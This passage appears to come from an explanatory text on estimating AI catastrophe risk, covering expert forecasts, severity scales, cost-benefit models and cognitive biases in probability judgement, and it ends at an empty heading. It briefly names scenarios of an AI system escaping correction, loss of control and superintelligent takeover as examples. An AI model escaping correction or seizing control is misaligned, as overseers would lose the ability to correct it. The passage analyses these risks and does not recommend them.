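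In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report more recent probabilities. They surveyed a separate group between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). They checked that each person's probabilities added up to one, and asked anyone whose probabilities didn't to reconsider them.

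| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The probabilities differ little between groups but much more within them. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

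Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts within each scenario, so the forecasts can be checked for consistency. The economists' median forecasts of annual growth around 2050 were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting those by the economists' probabilities for the scenarios gives 2.6%, close to the 2.5% they forecast without assuming any scenario. Asking separately about the scenarios' probabilities and their economic effects also showed that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of progress.

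The same check works for the estimates LEAP's experts gave in mid-2026 of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. The institute published medians for slow progress, for rapid progress and with no assumption about progress, but not for moderate progress. The last column shows what the moderate figure would have to be, given the AI experts' scenario probabilities.

| By | Slow | Rapid | No assumption | Implied for moderate |
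|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5.7% |

All three implied figures fall between slow and rapid, so the answers are reasonably consistent. The check is rough because it combines two surveys of different people, and because medians, unlike means, don't have to satisfy the formula.

The scenario probabilities are probably out of date, because they predate most of the progress of 2026 and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and that experts had underestimated it too. If the slow scenario had a probability of 15%, the moderate one 35% and the rapid one 50%, the risk by 2050 would be about 3.3% instead of 2%, with no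 change in the LEAP experts' estimates of the risk in each scenario.

The table also doesn't show what slowing AI down would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a roughly fivefold increase in risk between the slow world and the rapid one, but these worlds may differ in more than speed. A reckless race between companies, for example, could cause both fast progress and poor safeguards. A law that slowed progress without ending the race might then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five. To estimate the law's effect, the assessor has to ask experts what would happen if the government passed it.

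## How to estimate the harm and its cost

In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is now 1.35%, but "catastrophe" could mean anything from a market crash to human extinction. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a numerical estimate of the harm, usually in deaths or money.

### Whose losses, over what period, compared with what

In the grid scenario, the electricity company loses revenue and pays for repairs. A government would also count closed factories, spoiled food and patients who died when hospital generators ran out. Either total can be correct, so the assessor has to state whose losses it covers. They also have to state the period it covers, because some losses, such as firms leaving the region, may come years later.

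The baseline matters just as much, because criminals attacked power grids before they had AI. Suppose a $2 billion blackout has a 1% chance each year without AI and a 3% chance with it. The expected loss is $60 million a year, of which AI adds $40 million. Someone paying for grid defences needs the $60 million figure. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need a smaller one. If a rival's model would raise the chance to 2.5% anyway, holding this one back prevents only $10 million of expected loss a year.

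In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) recommends simulating the same process with and without AI. Comparing averages is not enough, because an AI system can make fewer routine errors than the people it replaces while adding a small chance of an extreme failure.

### Six severity levels

Precise loss figures are rarely available for events that have never happened, so many assessors use severity bands, which are defined ranges of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six bands.

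| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

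At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage threshold is $10 million per death. At level 4 it is $1 million per death, so the level 4 threshold of $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion. The unemployment row has a clearer error, with 12 million people out of work at level 4 but 15 thousand at level 5. Anyone adopting the scale should correct both rows first.

The scale also has rows for wars, environmental damage and social disorder, which help assessors rate catastrophes that kill few people. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* gives mass unemployment and the concentration of political power as examples. Assessors can choose a level using records of similar events, simulations, the number of people who use the system, or expert judgement.

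The bands get wider towards the top, from a 35-fold range of deaths in level 2 to a range of more than 140-fold in level 5. Wide bands suit the poor evidence about extreme events, but they hide large differences, as the invented example shows. If nine in ten of its catastrophes each kill one million people and the tenth kills 100 million, the smaller catastrophe has a probability of 1.215% and belongs in level 4, while the larger has a probability of 0.135% and belongs in level 5.

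Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity with likelihood, in bands that each cover a factor of ten, to get a risk level from 0 to 9. Both catastrophes are at level 7. The level also depends on the period assessed. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years and the assessor rated only one year, both would be at level 6.

### How the rare case dominates

The average number of deaths in a catastrophe is

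$$0.9 \times 1\text{ million} + 0.1 \times 100\text{ million} = 10.9\text{ million}.$$

Multiplying by the 1.35% chance of a catastrophe gives the expected deaths over ten years:

$$0.0135 \times 10.9\text{ million} \approx 147{,}000.$$

The larger catastrophe supplies 135,000 of these, or about 92%, although it is nine times less likely than the smaller one.

An assessor who reports only the typical catastrophe will write "1.35%, one million deaths". Multiplying these gives 13,500 expected deaths, less than a tenth of the true figure. A reader who relies on that report may also choose the wrong safeguard, because cutting the chance of the larger catastrophe by a tenth prevents 13,500 expected deaths, while halving the chance of the smaller one prevents about 6,000.

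Banks face a similar problem, and Perrier describes two measures they use. Value at risk is the level that losses stay at or below with a chosen probability. In the invented example, it is zero deaths at 95%, one million at 99% and 100 million at 99.9%, so an assessor could report no danger by choosing the 95% cut-off. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the outcomes beyond the cut-off. It is about 2.9 million deaths for the worst 5% of outcomes and about 14.4 million for the worst 1%. Expected shortfall is the better measure for catastrophic risk because it includes the size of the largest losses.

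The total depends most on the share of catastrophes that have the deadliest endings, which is also the number with the least evidence. If only one catastrophe in 20 killed 100 million people, expected deaths would fall from 147,000 to about 80,000. If one in a thousand killed all eight billion people alive, that ending would add about 108,000 expected deaths. It is therefore better to report each ending separately, with its probability, as well as the total.

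### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare deaths with the cost of preventing them by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) puts European estimates at roughly half that.

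At $10 million each, the 147,000 expected deaths in the invented example come to about $1.5 trillion, or some $180 for every person alive. The assessor should state the choice to use an American figure for the whole world. A lower figure for poorer countries would match what people there can pay, but many people would reject it because it would make deaths there count for less.

### Jones's calculation

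In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same value to human extinction, starting with a 1% risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

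The $100,000 would be the right amount only if it bought complete safety. Jones assumes that half the risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. That enormous sum would therefore reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In his model, a country that spends a share $s$ of its GDP every year for ten years faces an extinction risk of

$$\delta(s) = 1\% \times \left(0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-6.9s}\right).$$

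The 6.9 makes one year's GDP, spread over the ten years ($s = 0.1$), remove half of the removable risk.

Jones then needs the value of surviving. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. After ten years that person has less life left, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so the figure falls to about 120. It is worth spending more until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly as much as the consumption people gave up for it. With his numbers, that happens when

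$$e^{6.9s} = 4.2\,(1-s)^2.$$

The 4.2 comes from multiplying the 6.9, the removable half, the 1% risk and the value of surviving. The squared term is there because giving up another dollar hurts more when people have already given up many. The solution is $s \approx 15.8\%$, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
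| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |

Very effective spending lowers the best share because a country can finish the job for less.

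Every answer in the table is large, but changing the inputs somewhat more makes the best share zero. At a starting risk of 0.1%, for example, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. To allow for this, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Each run finds the best spending for someone who knows the true values, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

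The weakest assumption is how effective the spending is, because Jones chose that value and did not measure it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026). In the baseline, spending that much once lowers the risk from 1% to only about 0.997%. If some safety measures are cheap and work well, a country should buy those first and might then need to spend far less than 15.8%. If no known measure works, money will not help until somebody invents one that does.

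Jones's conclusion that countries spend too little is therefore much more reliable than any of his percentages. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending, and that in some cases people would be better off not building the technology.

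### Future generations and discounting

Jones's baseline gives no value to people not yet born. He then adds as many future people as are alive today and values each at twice as much, because a newborn has about twice as much life ahead as the average American. This triples the value of surviving and raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

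That is only one extra generation. If a trillion future people counted equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives, or $10 trillion at the American value of $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that this kind of argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on it and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

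Discounting reduces the total value of future harms and benefits. At an annual rate $r$, a loss in $t$ years counts for $1/(1+r)^t$ as much as the same loss today. A death in 100 years counts for 37% as much as a present one at a 1% rate, and 5% at a 3% rate. A steady benefit that lasts forever is worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years of that benefit at 1%, and 33 years at 3%. At 0%, its value is infinite unless the assessor assumes that humanity will end.

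People discount future harms and benefits for several reasons, and the assessor should say which ones apply. A richer future society may benefit less from an extra dollar, which is a reason to discount money but not lives. Humanity may not survive to enjoy a benefit, but discounting for this counts extinction risk twice if the model already includes it. People may also care less about what happens later. That is an ethical judgement, and at 3% a year it determines the answer to most questions about the next century, regardless of the rest of the analysis.

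### The cost of precaution

Besides costing money, safety measures can delay a system, so people wait longer for whatever good it would have done. Jones's spending model leaves out this delay because it takes the arrival of AI as given. Lashkari objects that most proposed safety measures would also affect how AI develops, which makes decisions about safety spending hard to separate from decisions about AI development.

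Analysts can measure the benefit lost to a delay in the same units as the harm. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk in the invented example by a fifth, preventing about 29,000 expected deaths. Around 62 million people die each year. If the AI would have prevented even one in 2,000 of those deaths, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. The answer would change if the catastrophes included extinction, or if the benefits were doubtful. The loss also depends on which year's benefits the delay removes. When benefits grow over time, a one-year delay effectively removes those from the last year of the assessment period, when they are largest.

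The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years instead of 40. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy whenever the risk $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

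$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true of any risk below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is usually also an option. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks in the case where safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
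|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The undiscounted column follows from comparing the benefit of a year of research with the deaths that occur during that year. At a 50% risk, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%. At a 20% risk, it raises the chance from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. In the basic model, remaining life expectancy is 40 years, so one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year before the launch. Waiting therefore loses more people than it saves when the risk is below about 20%.

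The basic model overstates the harm from a short delay because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive will die decades from now. About 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the same rule would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 7%, which takes ten years from a starting point of 20%. Accounting for ageing would shorten the delay somewhat, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it gets older.

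Bostrom counts only existing people, which also matters. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delays make extinction less likely. Even people who think only of their own survival can disagree with him. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

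Lost economic growth is another cost of precaution. In an earlier paper, summarised in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% growth a year. The answer was 33% if they kept getting substantial benefit from extra income, and 2% or less if that benefit fell quickly as they got richer. If AI also halved death rates, people would accept a risk of about 25% even in the second case, because rich people value a longer life more than extra consumption. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens once the model allows for pauses and for growth without advanced AI.

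### Can anyone put a price on extinction?

Many people find it absurd to value extinction this way. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, while others live on. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death would not accept $10 million to be killed. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate and would end everything people hope to pass on. Lashkari and Chevalier both question whether extinction is equivalent to eight billion separate deaths. It could be much worse, though Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt it would be bad at all.

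The usual reply is that any budget implies a price per life saved. Chevalier calculates this price for asteroid defence, on which she estimates the United States has spent about $3 billion. She estimates that this spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would value those lives at $7.5 million each.

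The reply shows that governments can't avoid the trade-off, but the prices they end up with may still be wrong. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, because the probability of harm is disputed and a country that skimps on safety may gain economically.

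An assessor who refuses to put a monetary value on extinction can still report what each option would achieve for its cost. In the invented example, a $10 billion programme that lowered the risk from 1.35% to 1.25% would prevent about 10,900 expected deaths, at about $920,000 per death prevented. A committee that would pay $10 million to save a life through road safety but rejects this programme should explain whether it distrusts the estimate or values these lives less.

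## How far the estimates can be trusted

Every number used to reach the 1.35% in the invented example is someone's judgement, and psychologists have found systematic errors in such judgements. Some critics argue that governments should ignore even carefully produced probabilities of AI catastrophe.

### Detail that makes an event seem likelier

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. This is the conjunction rule, $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$, and people break it easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, although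 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman reworded "bank teller" as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case people had taken it to mean one who was not a feminist. In a new group, 57% still rated the narrower description, a bank teller who is also a feminist, as more likely. When asked to bet $10 on one of the two descriptions, 56% of people chose the narrower one. Training in statistics helped more, though 36% of a group of graduate students who had it still made the error. Knowing the subject did not help much. Hospital doctors who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same error in 91% of direct comparisons.

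Adding a cause has the same effect on forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely an outcome was, and asked others about the same outcome with a cause attached. The first row of the table comes from students, and the other two come from 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. The figures are geometric means of their estimates.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
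|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have read the short version as "suspension but no invasion", as Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

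However, the longer version may have raised the estimate by describing a route people had not thought of. In that case the 0.14% was too low, and the 0.47% might have been about right. The experiment shows that the two numbers can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone whose estimate rises after reading a scenario should ask whether they learned of a new route or only found one they already knew about easier to picture.

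Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the chance of a cause and its effect both happening, they judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and this higher number raises their estimate. In the invented example, a reader may remember that an uncorrected failure has a 25% chance of becoming a catastrophe and forget the three steps before it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that an added motive or cause raises the judged probability most when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself and had not already come to mind, which are the qualities a good scenario writer looks for in a cause.

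Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it happening. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the election.

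A story like AI 2027 gives readers a ready-made sequence of events, which probably raises their estimate of the ending it describes and may lower their estimate of endings that are harder to narrate. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways, so this bias can also make people too confident in safeguards.

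### Splitting a risk, or leaving part of it out

People also give the same event different probabilities depending on how finely it is divided. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report in *Support Theory* that listing the parts of a hypothesis, or "unpacking" it, raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. In one of their experiments, people judged that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

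Here the larger total was more accurate, because natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths. So unpacking can correct an estimate as well as inflate it.

The theory treats a judged probability as a share of support, where $s$ is the strength of evidence that a description brings to mind:

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Suppose people give "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so they judge the risk to be 10%. In a workshop, they then divide the catastrophe into three routes and give each a support of 0.6. The judged risk rises to $1.8/(1.8+9) \approx 17\%$ without any new evidence. If they also unpacked the safe outcomes and the support for those rose in the same proportion, to 16.2, the judged risk would return to 10%. Risk workshops rarely unpack the safe outcomes, because people attend them to think of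 things that could go wrong.

An incomplete list has the opposite effect. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full tree, people put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, that share should have risen to about 47%. People who saw the shortened tree put it at only 14%, because they mostly didn't think of the causes that had been left out.

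This is a practical problem for Kaplan and Garrick's "everything else" category, because the person filling it in will tend to make it too small. Memory also affects which routes get listed. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people consistently exaggerate some causes of death and underestimate others, and traced this partly to how much exposure each cause gets and how memorable it is. A list of AI risks drawn up from memory will probably favour risks that make good stories.

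### Correcting the estimates

It helps to estimate the whole before its parts and to keep both answers, so that the assessor can compare the sum of the parts with the first estimate. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 6%. They then give 4% to loss of control, 3% to deliberate misuse, 2% to an AI-assisted war and 1% to everything else, with the four defined so that they don't overlap. These add up to 10%. Either listing the parts brought to mind risks the assessor had missed, in which case 6% was too low, or splitting the whole inflated the estimates for the parts.

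The probabilities of all possible outcomes must also add up to 100%. This assessor gave "no catastrophe" 94%, so the total is 104%. Dividing everything by 1.04 fixes the sum but only lowers the catastrophe estimate to 9.6%, so if the original estimate was inflated, nearly all of the inflation remains. A better fix is to divide "no catastrophe" as finely as the catastrophe, for example into futures where progress stalls, developers catch the fault or outside defences hold, and then ask the assessor which numbers to change.

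To counter the effect of vividness, the assessor can write an opposing scenario that is equally long and detailed. For the grid attack, an engineer might notice an odd login and the company might cut the connection, so that the power stays on. Both scenarios are too specific to be likely, but a reader who has pictured both is less likely to think one is probable just because it is easy to imagine.

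A sequence cannot be more probable than its least probable step, which gives a further check on the estimates. Someone who thinks a Russian invasion of Poland has a 0.3% chance can't give 0.47% to an invasion followed by a diplomatic break. Asking for counts often helps too, as in "In how many of 1,000 possible futures does this happen?" Counts make it easier to see that every future containing the whole sequence also contains each of its steps, although experiments have given mixed results on how reliably this removes the error.

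Finally, the assessor can start from how often the event occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are known. For Linda, that figure would be the share of women who work as bank tellers. For failed correction in the invented example, it might be how often operators of chemical plants or payment systems fail to stop a fault before it does serious damage. The assessor writes the figure down first, then adjusts it for what is different about AI and gives the reasons.

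This method does not work for the final outcome. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. There are too few such deaths to establish a good trend, and any estimate would probably be very low and would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

### The case against using the numbers

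The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base their argument on that gap. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people may make such forecasts for research or private decisions, but they object to governments acting on them. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. An expert estimate of 10% justifies the restriction only to the extent that the reasons behind the estimate are sound.

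Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction through AI has no similar cases. A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory. That works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate the frequency of large ones. No such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

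Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, though people often trust forecasters because of their track records. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Showing with 95% reliability that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

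Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The two forecasters give identical answers to the other 99,000, so those could be left out, and a tournament could feasibly ask the remaining 1,000. This weakens the statistical argument, but the objection about transfer still holds, because a good record on rare bankruptcies and earthquakes would not show skill at predicting what superhuman AI will do.

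Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions and so carry the burden of proof. This is a poor rule for an assessor, who has to look for errors in both directions, though it may be fair in a public debate.

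They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would make it worse, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high.

### When "if" turns into "then"

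Scenarios can mislead even when they contain no numbers. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises ethicists who write about nanotechnology and human enhancement for sentences that begin with a possible development and end with a duty that applies now. One example is the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change criminal law to hold machines responsible. The development is only a possibility in the first half of the sentence, but by the second half readers are treating it as a fact.

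The effect is strongest in an argument about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thinks campaigners drop the condition and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. On this view, people have a limited amount of concern, and giving it to incredible futures leaves less for technologies that are already changing their lives.

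Nordmann contrasts these arguments with a warning that the Netherlands will be submerged within decades if current warming trends continue. That warning leads people to examine its condition by asking whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them. A good AI scenario, such as "If AI does most AI research, a system may escape correction", should likewise lead people to ask how close companies are to automating research and what they are doing to keep systems correctable.

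Grunwald argues that speculation has a place if the writer makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. On this view, thinking about speculative futures is exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. The rule seems workable for scenarios too, but it needs to be applied to each sentence, because summaries usually omit the "if" that makes a claim conditional.

Probabilities make it easier to catch an author who presents a conditional risk as the overall risk. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 2.25% if AI comes to do most AI research. That has a probability of 0.6, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.35%. Nordmann's complaint therefore applies less to a properly calculated risk than to a story told without any estimate of how likely its opening is.

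The philosopher Gregor Betz takes a stricter view, often called possibilism. He argues that when scientists don't understand a system well enough to justify probabilities, their models and scenarios can show only what is possible. He says they should then sort futures into those they have shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those they have ruled out, and those that someone has described but nobody has yet confirmed as possible or ruled out.

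By this standard, the grid attack scenario is fairly well supported, because criminals have carried out most of its steps separately. People have also described a takeover by a superintelligent system, but whether it is possible remains unsettled. Sorting scenarios this way is honest and helps researchers decide where to work next, but it can't determine which of two unsettled dangers deserves the larger budget. For that, Betz proposes deciding without probabilities, using the rules described in the section on choosing actions across several scenarios.

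### The case for writing them down

Defenders of probabilities reply that anyone who acts on a risk already treats it as large or small. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ that has probability $p$. On average it pays for itself if

$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

A government that refuses to spend $10 billion to prevent a $10 trillion loss is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 0.1%. It may have other reasons for refusing, such as doubts about whether the measure would work or objections to restricting people's freedom. But if its only reason is that the danger is remote, it is relying on an estimate it hasn't published.

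The threshold also shows how much accuracy a decision needs. If one group of forecasters puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%, their estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both groups would support a measure that is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. They would disagree about a measure that is worth taking only above 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters most for decisions like this one. It makes sense to check whether the difference between the estimates would change the decision before arguing about which estimate is right.

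A numerical estimate also gives critics something more definite to test than a statement that the risk is "serious". Because AI 2027 published the figures and code for its timeline model, titotal could show that the model was fragile. Readers of Carlsmith's argument can likewise say which of its six premises they reject.

Words like that also hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

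Numbers don't remove the problem entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of AI doom as a techno-optimist's position. They think that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label. If officials turn 15% back into "fairly low", the calculation has achieved little. But readers could at least see from the number that Khan and the experts meant different things, which the word "optimist" alone would not have shown them.

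The defenders have the better argument on whether to write estimates down, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how much authority to give them, since a precise figure from a respected forecaster is no better supported than the reasons behind it. An assessor can accept both arguments by publishing the number with the reasons for it and the confidence in it, and by not treating the number as a finding.

### A precedent from climate science

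Climate researchers had this dispute in 2001. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. Its 2001 report used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the experts who understood the scenarios refused to estimate this, people who knew less would do it instead.

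The published range alone doesn't show which temperatures within it are more likely, so readers have to guess. If they treat every temperature in the range as equally likely, the probability of warming above 4.5°C is $(5.8-4.5)/(5.8-1.4) \approx 30\%$. If they assume that the middle is most likely and that the probability falls in a straight line to zero at both ends, it is about 17%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped build the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often people have fewer children or abandon coal. They also feared that experts' opinions would give a false impression of knowledge and lead people to dismiss the uncertainty.

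Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. In July 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely, combined them with uncertainty about the climate, and published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Their calculation was careful, but it assumed equal weights, which the scenario team had never done.

The IPCC assigned likelihoods to the outcomes of each scenario but not to the scenarios themselves. In its 2021 report, a scenario with intermediate emissions is "very likely" to bring warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by the end of the century, compared with the late nineteenth century. This is a conditional probability based on physics, and whether the condition is met depends on what governments and companies decide.

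Many climate studies used the scenario with the highest emissions as if it were what would happen without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible, and they wanted researchers to say how likely the scenarios were. The IPCC's 2021 report noted that such high emissions were considered unlikely. Adrian Raftery and colleagues had already assigned probabilities to future warming in 2017, estimating a median of 3.2°C by 2100 and a likely range of 2.0 to 4.9°C.

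Later history mostly supports Schneider's view of how readers behave, since they judged how likely the scenarios were whether or not the experts did. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions depend on choices, which is why projections are still made conditional on those choices. Someone assessing AI risk can likewise state the risk under each policy separately, and can mark any extreme scenario as unlikely if its authors believe it is.

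A conditional probability is most useful when the link between condition and result is well understood, so it is less useful for AI than for climate. Climate scientists know far more about what a given amount of carbon dioxide does than about how much people will emit. In AI it is closer to the reverse, because forecasters have some evidence about how fast systems will improve but much less about whether a very capable system would cause a catastrophe.

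### How forecasters have done

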